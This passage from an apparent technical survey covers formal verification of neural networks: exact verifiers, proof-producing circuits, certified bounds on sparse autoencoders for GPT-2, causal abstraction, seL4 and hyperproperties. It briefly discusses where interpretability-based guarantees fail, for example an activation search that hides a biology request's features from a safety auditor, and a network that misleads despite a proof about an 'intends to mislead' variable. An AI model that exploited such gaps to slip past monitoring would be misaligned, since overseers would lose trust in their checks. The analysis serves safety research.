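For example, suppose the network that computes the larger of two numbers takes X1 between 1 and 3 and X2 between 2 and 4, and outputs above 5 are bad. Computing a separate range for each neuron gave an upper bound of 5.5, which doesn't rule out a bad output. An exact verifier splits the problem according to which neurons are active. If X1 is larger, then Y2 is 0 and the output is X1, which is at most 3. Otherwise, Y1 is 0 and the output is X2, which is at most 4. The output is therefore at most 4 in both cases, so no input gives a bad output.

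Each neuron can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. Most verifiers therefore approximate. Like the range analysis, they are sound but may fail to reach an answer.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether verifiers themselves work correctly. When a verifier finds an input that produces a bad output, anyone can check it by running the network, but when it reports that there is none, the user has to trust the verifier, and verifiers have had bugs. Some can write out a proof for an independent program to check, but the proof may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper suggests two smaller proofs, one that a version of the network with merged neurons has no bad outputs and one that this version's outputs include all of the original's. It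 describes the method as work in progress and leaves evaluation for later.

### Circuits that agree on a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits, the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Their first guarantee, *input robustness*, covers every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. With everything outside the circuit fixed to constant values, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for each of these inputs.

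A verifier normally handles one network, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network, with both receiving the same input. They then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ.

The second guarantee, *patching robustness*, applies when the circuit runs on a fixed reference input and the rest of the network has the activations it would have on another input z. For every z in a region, the output must stay within δ of the network's normal output. To check this, the copied circuit receives the reference input, the full network receives z, and the copy takes its missing activations from the full network. The proof therefore covers infinitely many interchange interventions.

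These guarantees can give different verdicts on the same circuit. In the network for the larger number, suppose X1 is between 4 and 5 and X2 is between 1 and 2. Y2 is then always 0 and Y1 is between 2 and 4. Consider a circuit that contains only Y3:

| Value given to Y1 | Largest error in the output |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 |
| 3, the middle of its range | ½ |
| Its value on any other input in the region | 1 |

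With δ = 1, the circuit fails with zeros and passes with the other two. Passing with the constant 3 also doesn't guarantee that it passes with every value Y1 can take.

Hadad and colleagues tested networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet). The units of the circuits were neurons for the digits and *filters*, each of which looks for one pattern across an image, for the others. A greedy search removed units one at a time as long as the remaining circuit passed a test. One version tested sampled inputs, and the other asked the verifier α,β-CROWN. For input robustness, over 100 runs per dataset, the averages were:

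| Data | Circuit size, sampling | Robust, sampling | Circuit size, verifier | Time, verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling version took less than a second on average. All the verifier's circuits were robust because the search kept a removal only if the verifier approved it. For patching robustness, between 33 and 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed the verifier's test. Requiring proof generally made the circuits only slightly larger, but on handwritten digits the circuits with proofs were the smallest, with 17 neurons on average instead of 19 or 20.

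The third guarantee is *minimality*. Hadad and colleagues illustrate its four versions with a small network that outputs the exclusive-or of six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. For inputs x1 and x2, the parts are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1", and v6 = 0, so the network outputs x2.

| Version | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | v1 to v5 |
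| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

Removing one part at a time isn't enough to show that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. The circuit v1, v2, v3 gives wrong answers if only v2 or only v3 is removed, but correct answers if both are removed, because v2 and v3 cancel each other out.

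This can't happen if adding parts to a correct circuit never breaks it. The greedy search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that combining the first two guarantees ensures that added parts never break a correct circuit, provided that the patching region contains the input region and any mixture of reachable activations is itself reachable. Many regions fail the second condition because, as Grant and colleagues explain, mixing neuron values is safe in general only if the natural values fill a box.

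A circuit with all three guarantees still isn't a causal abstraction, because none of the guarantees depends on what its activations mean. They would hold even if the circuit used an algorithm nobody had thought of. They cover swaps outside the circuit, which are predicted to change almost nothing.

### Sparse stand-ins for a layer

Explanations of language models often describe a substitute for part of the model. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs a layer's activations from a much longer list of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A *transcoder* uses features in the same way to imitate the computation of one part of a layer. Researchers label each feature by having a language model summarise the texts that activate it, and then read the labels as a description of the original model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds on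 how much such a substitute can differ from the layer it replaces.

They call a substitute *δ-equivalent* to the model on a set of activations if, for every point H in the set,

the largest difference in any coordinate between the layer's result and the substitute's result is at most δ.

The layer's result is H itself for an autoencoder and the output of the part being imitated for a transcoder. By this definition, the compressed network without Y2 is 1.5-equivalent to the full network for the larger number on the region considered earlier.

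The set is meant to contain the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produce. Ideally, a verifier would start with the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model uses for them. For each word, it would take the embeddings of all its synonyms and everything between them, and follow these through the layers. Current verifiers can't do this for a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff run paraphrases through the model, record one target word's activations at a given layer, and take the smallest box that contains them.

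The box contains points that no sentence produces, and another paraphrase might fall outside it, so the proof covers every point in the box but not necessarily every paraphrase.

The smallest valid δ is too hard to compute, so they bound it from both sides. They get the lower bound by searching for points with large errors, since a point with an error of 40 shows that δ must be at least 40. They get the upper bound from a verifier. If it can prove that δ = 100 is valid, they try 50, and if that fails, they try values in between. The lower bound can be too low. In the compressed network, for example, a search that tried only the input (2, 4) would find an error of 1, although the smallest valid δ is 1.5.

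Both bounds rise in the later layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, so the poor match there is real and not just a weakness of the verifier.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This cut the certified bound by about 90 percent. The typical bound was still around 50 in at least one coordinate, though, and for a quarter of the test sentences it was above 800. Boxes of a fixed size show where the training helps. The table gives the median certified bound when every activation may vary by the stated amount:

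| Allowed variation | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Close to the original sentence, the retrained version is worse. It gives up some accuracy on ordinary inputs for smaller errors elsewhere.

A small δ is useful to someone reading the features only if the features are stable. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values each feature can take in the box. A feature is sure to stay among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 pass this test.

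That doesn't show the autoencoder is at fault, because GPT-2 itself changes its prediction of the next token on 21 percent of paraphrases that replace a single word. If the model's computation changes, a faithful description of it should change too.

The paper's main example is a request to Gemma 2 2B about culturing a sample in a laboratory. A search found activations that pushed all four biological features out of the top eight, so a safety auditor relying on the top eight might miss the subject. Ladner and Althoff present this as the effect of a synonym, but the search could choose any point in the box of activations, and the one it found may not correspond to any sentence.

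Each of these proofs covers one layer. To combine them into a guarantee about the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the box for the next block. The present boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Even with large enough boxes, the errors would add up across layers.

δ-equivalence does cover some interventions, namely any that leave the layer's activations inside the box. But it compares only what the layer and its substitute produce. The features belong to the substitute, and the proof doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with them or that their labels are right. It is a statement about approximation, weaker than a causal abstraction with the features as variables.

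### Theorems about swaps

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) comes closer to causal abstraction. It simplifies a network by keeping some units and replacing others, and then asks how often the two networks give different answers after the same swap on the units they share. Let the *lead* be the gap between the original network's highest score and its second highest after the swap. For any ε above 0,

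P(answers differ) ≤ P(lead ≤ 2ε) + P(some score differs by more than ε)

If no score differs by more than ε, the winner loses at most ε and a rival gains at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε survives. For example, if the lead is 2ε or less on 2 percent of swaps and some score differs by more than ε on 1 percent, the answers differ on at most 3 percent of swaps.

This theorem concerns interchange interventions, so it bounds the error of an approximate causal abstraction. The inequality always holds, but the two probabilities on its right side depend on the distribution of swaps, and the paper measures the distortion of the scores on data. A verifier could remove the last term for a limited region by proving that no score there differs by more than ε. However, the simplified network's variables are still units, and the theorem doesn't establish what they represent.

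*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers 64 candidate causal models and certifies when the candidates that fit a network must agree about an intervention. In one example, six well-chosen interventions left only the correct candidate for each of two networks. To examine the risk that no candidate is correct, the paper tests "bypass" networks, which behave correctly but don't use the pointer, a variable in every candidate that determines where the output comes from. Every candidate predicts that flipping the pointer changes where the output comes from, but flipping it has no effect in these networks.

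The paper's method chooses only interventions on which the candidates disagree. They all agree about the pointer, so the method never tries the swap that would show they are wrong. EvoSCM also looks for disagreements between its candidates, so it could miss the same kind of error. Agreement among candidates proves something about the network only if we also assume that one of them is right.

None of these results proves that a human-readable algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a trained network. The theorem in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* bounds the error of an approximate abstraction, and the others concern accuracy, agreement over a region or statistical fit.

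### AI-written proofs

Ladner and Althoff used generative AI to help write their proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step of a proof. This shows that AI can help with the general argument, in this case that the extra steps of their algorithm never underestimate the error. Lean checked the proof about those extra steps but not the existing verifier that the algorithm relies on, so a bug in the verifier could still make a bound wrong.

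The general argument has to be written only once, but the computation has to run for every case. Their computation takes about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, or about 56 hours for 200 test sentences and GPT-2's 12 layers. AI help with the Lean proofs doesn't shorten that time.

AI could reduce this computation indirectly by finding better strategies. In the proofs about networks that find the largest of four numbers, a better strategy cut the computation from 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²⁵. Each strategy needs its own proof that it never overstates the network's accuracy, and if AI made those proofs easy to produce, researchers could try many more strategies. They would still need to understand the network well enough to keep the bounds from becoming trivial.

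## Which properties carry over from an abstract model to the real system

Proving that an implementation meets a specification is useful mainly because properties proved of the specification can then carry over to the implementation, without a second proof about the more complicated system. Many hopes for interpretability depend on the same inference. If a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network, and the algorithm never does something dangerous, the network shouldn't do it either. Even in verification, this inference works for some kinds of property and fails for others. Examples and calculations below without a named source do not come from any paper.

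### Properties of single behaviours

An hour clock, the specification, never shows 13. A clock with minutes implements it, so its hour display never shows 13 either. The same reasoning works for any property of visible behaviours. Let T be the set of visible behaviours of the implementation, S the set that the specification allows, and P the set of behaviours that have the property. Refinement means that every behaviour in T is also in S. If every behaviour in S is in P, then every behaviour in T is in P.

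The property has to tolerate stuttering steps, so "the hour changes at every step" is useless for this purpose.

Properties of internal variables carry over too, but they have to be restated in terms of the real system's variables. In the averaging system A, the count num never goes down. Under the refinement mapping from B to A, num stands for the number of inputs in B's list that already have an output, so in B this number never goes down. B has no variable called num, so anyone who wants to use the result has to know the mapping.

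### Properties that compare behaviours

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) describes a system that holds a secret bit h and nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of h. The security policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The system meets this policy because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the value of h. A second system always outputs h. It is a correct refinement, because the first system allows everything it does, but it violates the policy by revealing the secret.

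| System | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 | Meets the policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs 0, 1 or h | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Always outputs h | 0 | 1 | No |
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This is the *refinement paradox*. Whether a run leaks information depends on which other runs are possible. A run with h = 1 and output 1 is harmless if the output could also have been 1 with h = 0, and a leak otherwise.

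Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of behaviours a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property is a set of behaviours, and a system has it if all its behaviours are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of behaviours, and a system has it if its whole set of behaviours is a member. Refinement can remove behaviours, and the smaller set that remains may not be a member, so the real system may lack a hyperproperty that the abstract model has.

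Requirements on averages can fail in the same way. Suppose a specification allows two executions of a server, one with a response time of 0.2 seconds and one with 1.6 seconds. Their mean response time is 0.9 seconds, which meets a target of one second. A server that always takes 1.6 seconds refines this specification but misses the target.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that still hold when behaviours are removed. One such hyperproperty requires a system to look deterministic to anyone who can't see the secrets. Two runs that start out looking the same to that person must continue to look the same. Removing a run leaves fewer pairs to compare, so it can't create a violation. The system that outputs 0, 1 or h fails this stricter requirement before any refinement, so it can't serve as the specification of a secure system.

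A verifier can often prove a requirement on pairs of runs by treating two copies of the program as one system and using ordinary induction. Suppose a program sets t to x + h and then outputs t − h, where x is public and h is secret. If two copies run with the same x and with secrets h1 and h2, then t1 − h1 and t2 − h2 both equal x after the first step. This invariant of the combined system implies that the two outputs are equal. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works, with k copies, for every safety hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown with at most k runs.

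Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the requirements that nobody can judge from a single execution. Robustness is a common requirement on neural networks. To see whether a small change to an image changes the network's answer, one has to compare two runs.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known case of property transfer in practice is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs that connects these layers:

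| Layer | What it describes |
| --- | --- |
| Security properties | Which programs may change or learn what |
| Abstract specification | What each call to the kernel does, without the details of how |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms, translated automatically from a prototype in the language Haskell |
| C code | The kernel as programmers wrote it |
| Binary | The machine code that the processor runs |

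The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 of them and took 200,000 lines, which a computer checked. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues give the effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the abstract specification | 20.5 |
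| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proving that the binary matches the C code | 2 |

(Other accounts give about 25 person-years. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, attach that number to the correctness proof alone, whereas Trustworthy Systems counts design, documentation and programming in it.)

The team spent about 9 of the 20.5 person-years on general tools. In the proof relating the abstract and executable specifications, it spent 80 percent of its effort on invariants and 20 percent on showing that the two layers correspond. Users and testers had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest, and the team found another 144 during the proof.

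*Integrity* means that a program can't change anything it has no permission to change. It is a requirement on single steps, so once the team had proved it for the abstract specification, it also held for the C code without a separate proof. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly for the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

*Confidentiality* means that a program can't learn anything it has no permission to read. Refinement doesn't always preserve it, a problem known as the refinement paradox. The abstract specification left some choices open, and a correct implementation could have made those choices depend on another program's secrets. The team therefore chose a version of confidentiality that refinement preserves. That version allows no open choice that a program could observe, so they had to write a deterministic variant of the specification and repair the existing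 proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. The confidentiality proof itself took 20.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues think this still took far less work than a direct proof, which they put at 20 person-years or more.

They also had to change the kernel's scheduler, which decides what runs next, because the original could let one group of programs influence when another ran. The new scheduler gives each group a turn in a fixed order. Murray and colleagues found other features that the kernel's users must switch off between isolated groups. For example, no group may have the power to destroy a channel it shares with another, because the channel's disappearance would give the other group information.

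Every proof in the chain depends on assumptions, and the seL4 team publishes them. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they include the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code are correct, in the version for ARM processors.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel and starts it in a proper state.
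- No device overwrites the kernel by accessing memory directly.
- For confidentiality only, the model contains every channel through which information can flow.

The team knows that the last assumption is false, because none of its models describes time. A program that can measure how long something takes may learn a secret even though the theorem is true, because the theorem covers only the channels in the model. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing channels and a version for several processor cores as work in progress.

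The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, but it has found small defects in every unverified part, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but it is what one would expect if the proofs are sound and the remaining errors are in the parts they don't cover.

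CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, extends the idea from one program to every program it compiles. If someone proves that every behaviour of a C program has some property, the compiled program has it too, without a new proof. Klein and colleagues note that the CompCert theorem assumes that a program follows the C standard. Kernels break that standard on purpose, so the seL4 team uses an ordinary compiler and an automatic tool that proves the compiled code matches the C code. As evidence that compiler proofs are worthwhile, the seL4 project cites a study that used about six years of computing time to look for errors in CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study in which the test program could not find wrong-code errors.

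### The argument for networks

For a neural network, the argument would go like this:

1. The algorithm H is a causal abstraction of the network.
2. H never does X.
3. So the network never does X.

The conclusion follows if the first two statements cover every input the network will receive and X means the same thing in H as in the network. When X is visible in the output, the argument uses only the part of the first statement that requires H and the network to give the same outputs. Their behavior under interventions doesn't matter.

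A property of the abstract model may not carry over to inputs outside the tested range. The account H, which computes the maximum by halving the sum of D and S, never outputs a number larger than both inputs. Suppose we add a fourth middle neuron to the network, Y4 = ReLU(X1 − 1000), and add its value to the output. Y4 is 0 for whole-number inputs from 1 to 1,000, so if the alignment ignores Y4, all 10¹² pairs of base and source inputs in that range pass the tests for both D and S. But on the inputs 1,003 and 2, the network outputs 1,006, which is larger than both.

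A perfect score on those swaps is an exact result for inputs up to 1,000. It applies to the deployed network only if something else keeps larger inputs out. Murray and colleagues avoid this gap by assuming that all programs running on the kernel are malicious and cooperate, so their theorem covers any sequence of instructions those programs might run.

If H matches the network only approximately, the argument still gives a bound. H never does X, so every time the network does X, their outputs must differ:

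P(network does X) ≤ P(outputs differ)

If the outputs agree on 99.9 percent of requests, the network does X on at most 1,000 requests in a million. That rate may be acceptable if X is a spelling mistake, but not if X must never happen. The bound also holds only for the distribution of requests the researcher tested, and H does not help find the requests where the network and H disagree.

The abstract model H can support claims only about variables that it includes. Suppose H explains how a language model adds two numbers. "H never reveals a password" is true, but only because H has no variable for passwords, so it is not evidence that the language model never reveals one.

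A related problem affects internal variables. Suppose H has a variable labelled "intends to mislead" and someone proves that it is never true. For the network, this means that certain activations never enter the region that the alignment map gives this label. The network could still mislead people if the label is wrong or if activations outside the region can produce misleading answers. In the averaging example, the translation of num was exact because num had a definition, but a map learned from examples by gradient descent has no such definition to check it against.

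Some requirements fail to carry over even when the abstraction is exact and covers every input. An example is the handcrafted network for hierarchical equality, on the inputs in which the first pair of shapes matches and the second doesn't. The algorithm answers "False" to all of them, so its output conceals which two shapes differ. The network's output is a score, and the score depends on the shapes:

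| Second pair | Network's score | Algorithm's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle and pentagon | 0.130 | False |
| Square and pentagon | 0.158 | False |
| Square and triangle | 0.162 | False |

Anyone who can read the score can tell which shapes were in the mismatched pair. The map merges three scores into one answer, which discards the differences that reveal the shapes. This failure differs from the refinement paradox because the network makes no free choices. Timing differences are lost in the same way in seL4, where the specification has no variable for the duration of a call. A causal abstraction has to match the network's behaviour exactly and can't leave choices open, so if the map kept every difference between outputs, requirements on pairs of runs would carry over as well.

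On the inputs that an exact abstraction covers, the neurons that the alignment ignores can't make the modelled output wrong, but they may still control outputs that H doesn't model. For example, if H explains the text that an AI agent writes, but the alignment ignores the neurons that determine which programs the agent runs, a proof about H doesn't restrict those programs.

Devices with direct access to memory pose a similar problem for seL4, since they can overwrite the kernel without going through it. The remedy is to avoid such devices or verify the software that controls them. For a network, someone would have to prove that the ignored activations can't affect X. The circuits with verified patching robustness have this type of guarantee, but only for small networks and limited input regions.

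### Descriptions and requirements

The second statement in the argument, that H never does X, can be false. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers but drops the carry from the ones to the tens, so that 17 + 25 gives 32. The algorithm "add the ones, add the tens, drop the carry" may be a perfect causal abstraction of this network, with an IIA of 100 percent. But the network gets 45 percent of sums wrong if all last digits are equally likely.

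A program specification states what people want, and it can be right even if no existing system meets it. When a refinement proof fails because the program does something the specification forbids, the programmer normally changes the program. H is instead a description of the network and is correct if it matches what the network does, so when an interchange intervention gives a different result from the one H predicts, the researcher changes H or the alignment. An exact match at the end of that process is therefore no evidence that the network is good at its task.

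This contrast is weaker in practice because verifiers may also revise the abstract specification during the proof. The seL4 kernel's developers wrote the Haskell prototype on which the executable specification was based, while a separate verification team wrote the abstract specification. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of all these changes fixed errors in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. The abstract specification therefore partly describes the kernel that the team had built. Klein and colleagues accept the objection that such a proof only shows that the code has no more bugs than the specification. They responded by also proving integrity and confidentiality, which are much closer to what a buyer of a secure kernel would ask for.

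Verifying a network would take the same two steps: showing that H matches the network, and showing that H meets a requirement written without looking at H. For the adding network, the requirement is ordinary addition, and H fails it at the first carry. A requirement such as "never helps anyone do serious harm" is much harder to write in terms of H's variables. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about their own work, that formal proof can never fully settle whether a team built the right system, because "the right system" is an idea in people's heads and has no formal definition.

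### How much assurance to ask for

Some researchers want proofs for AI systems comparable to those for seL4. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that the only path to guaranteed control is to build AI systems that provably meet requirements written by people, and they expected interpretability to help with the proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a scheme with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model.

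Both proposals begin with the requirement, so a correct description of a faulty algorithm would not pass. The difficulty lies in the other parts. seL4's requirements concern memory and permissions, which have exact definitions inside a computer, and its assumptions about the outside world mostly concern one chip. A requirement about harm to people needs a model of people, and the proof would apply to real people only as far as that model is accurate. As far as the project knows, the seL4 proofs were not wrong about any of the verified code, but they missed timing channels because the model did not include time.

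A more modest goal is to prove universal claims about a limited set of inputs, for example that a certain part of the network can't activate a forbidden feature on any input in the set. Such a claim doesn't establish that the model will never produce harmful output, but it is precise enough for a verifier to search for a counterexample. seL4's guarantee is similarly limited, since it covers the kernel but not the applications running on it, which may still crash. The limit is a bigger problem for a language model because users choose the inputs, so someone has to keep those inputs within the set or detect when they fall outside it.

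Other researchers don't expect guarantees from interpretability. Neel Nanda favours a pragmatic approach that works on real models and judges methods by whether they help, even if the understanding they give is partial. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects such deep understanding to still apply when the model changes.

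A partial understanding of a network can be enough to find a fault even when it isn't enough to rule one out. Concluding that the network never does X requires H to be right on every input and about everything relevant to X, but one input is enough to show that it sometimes does X. An incomplete H can suggest which input to try, and running the network on that input shows whether it does X there. For example, a researcher who suspects that the adding network drops its carries can test it on 17 + 25, which requires a carry.
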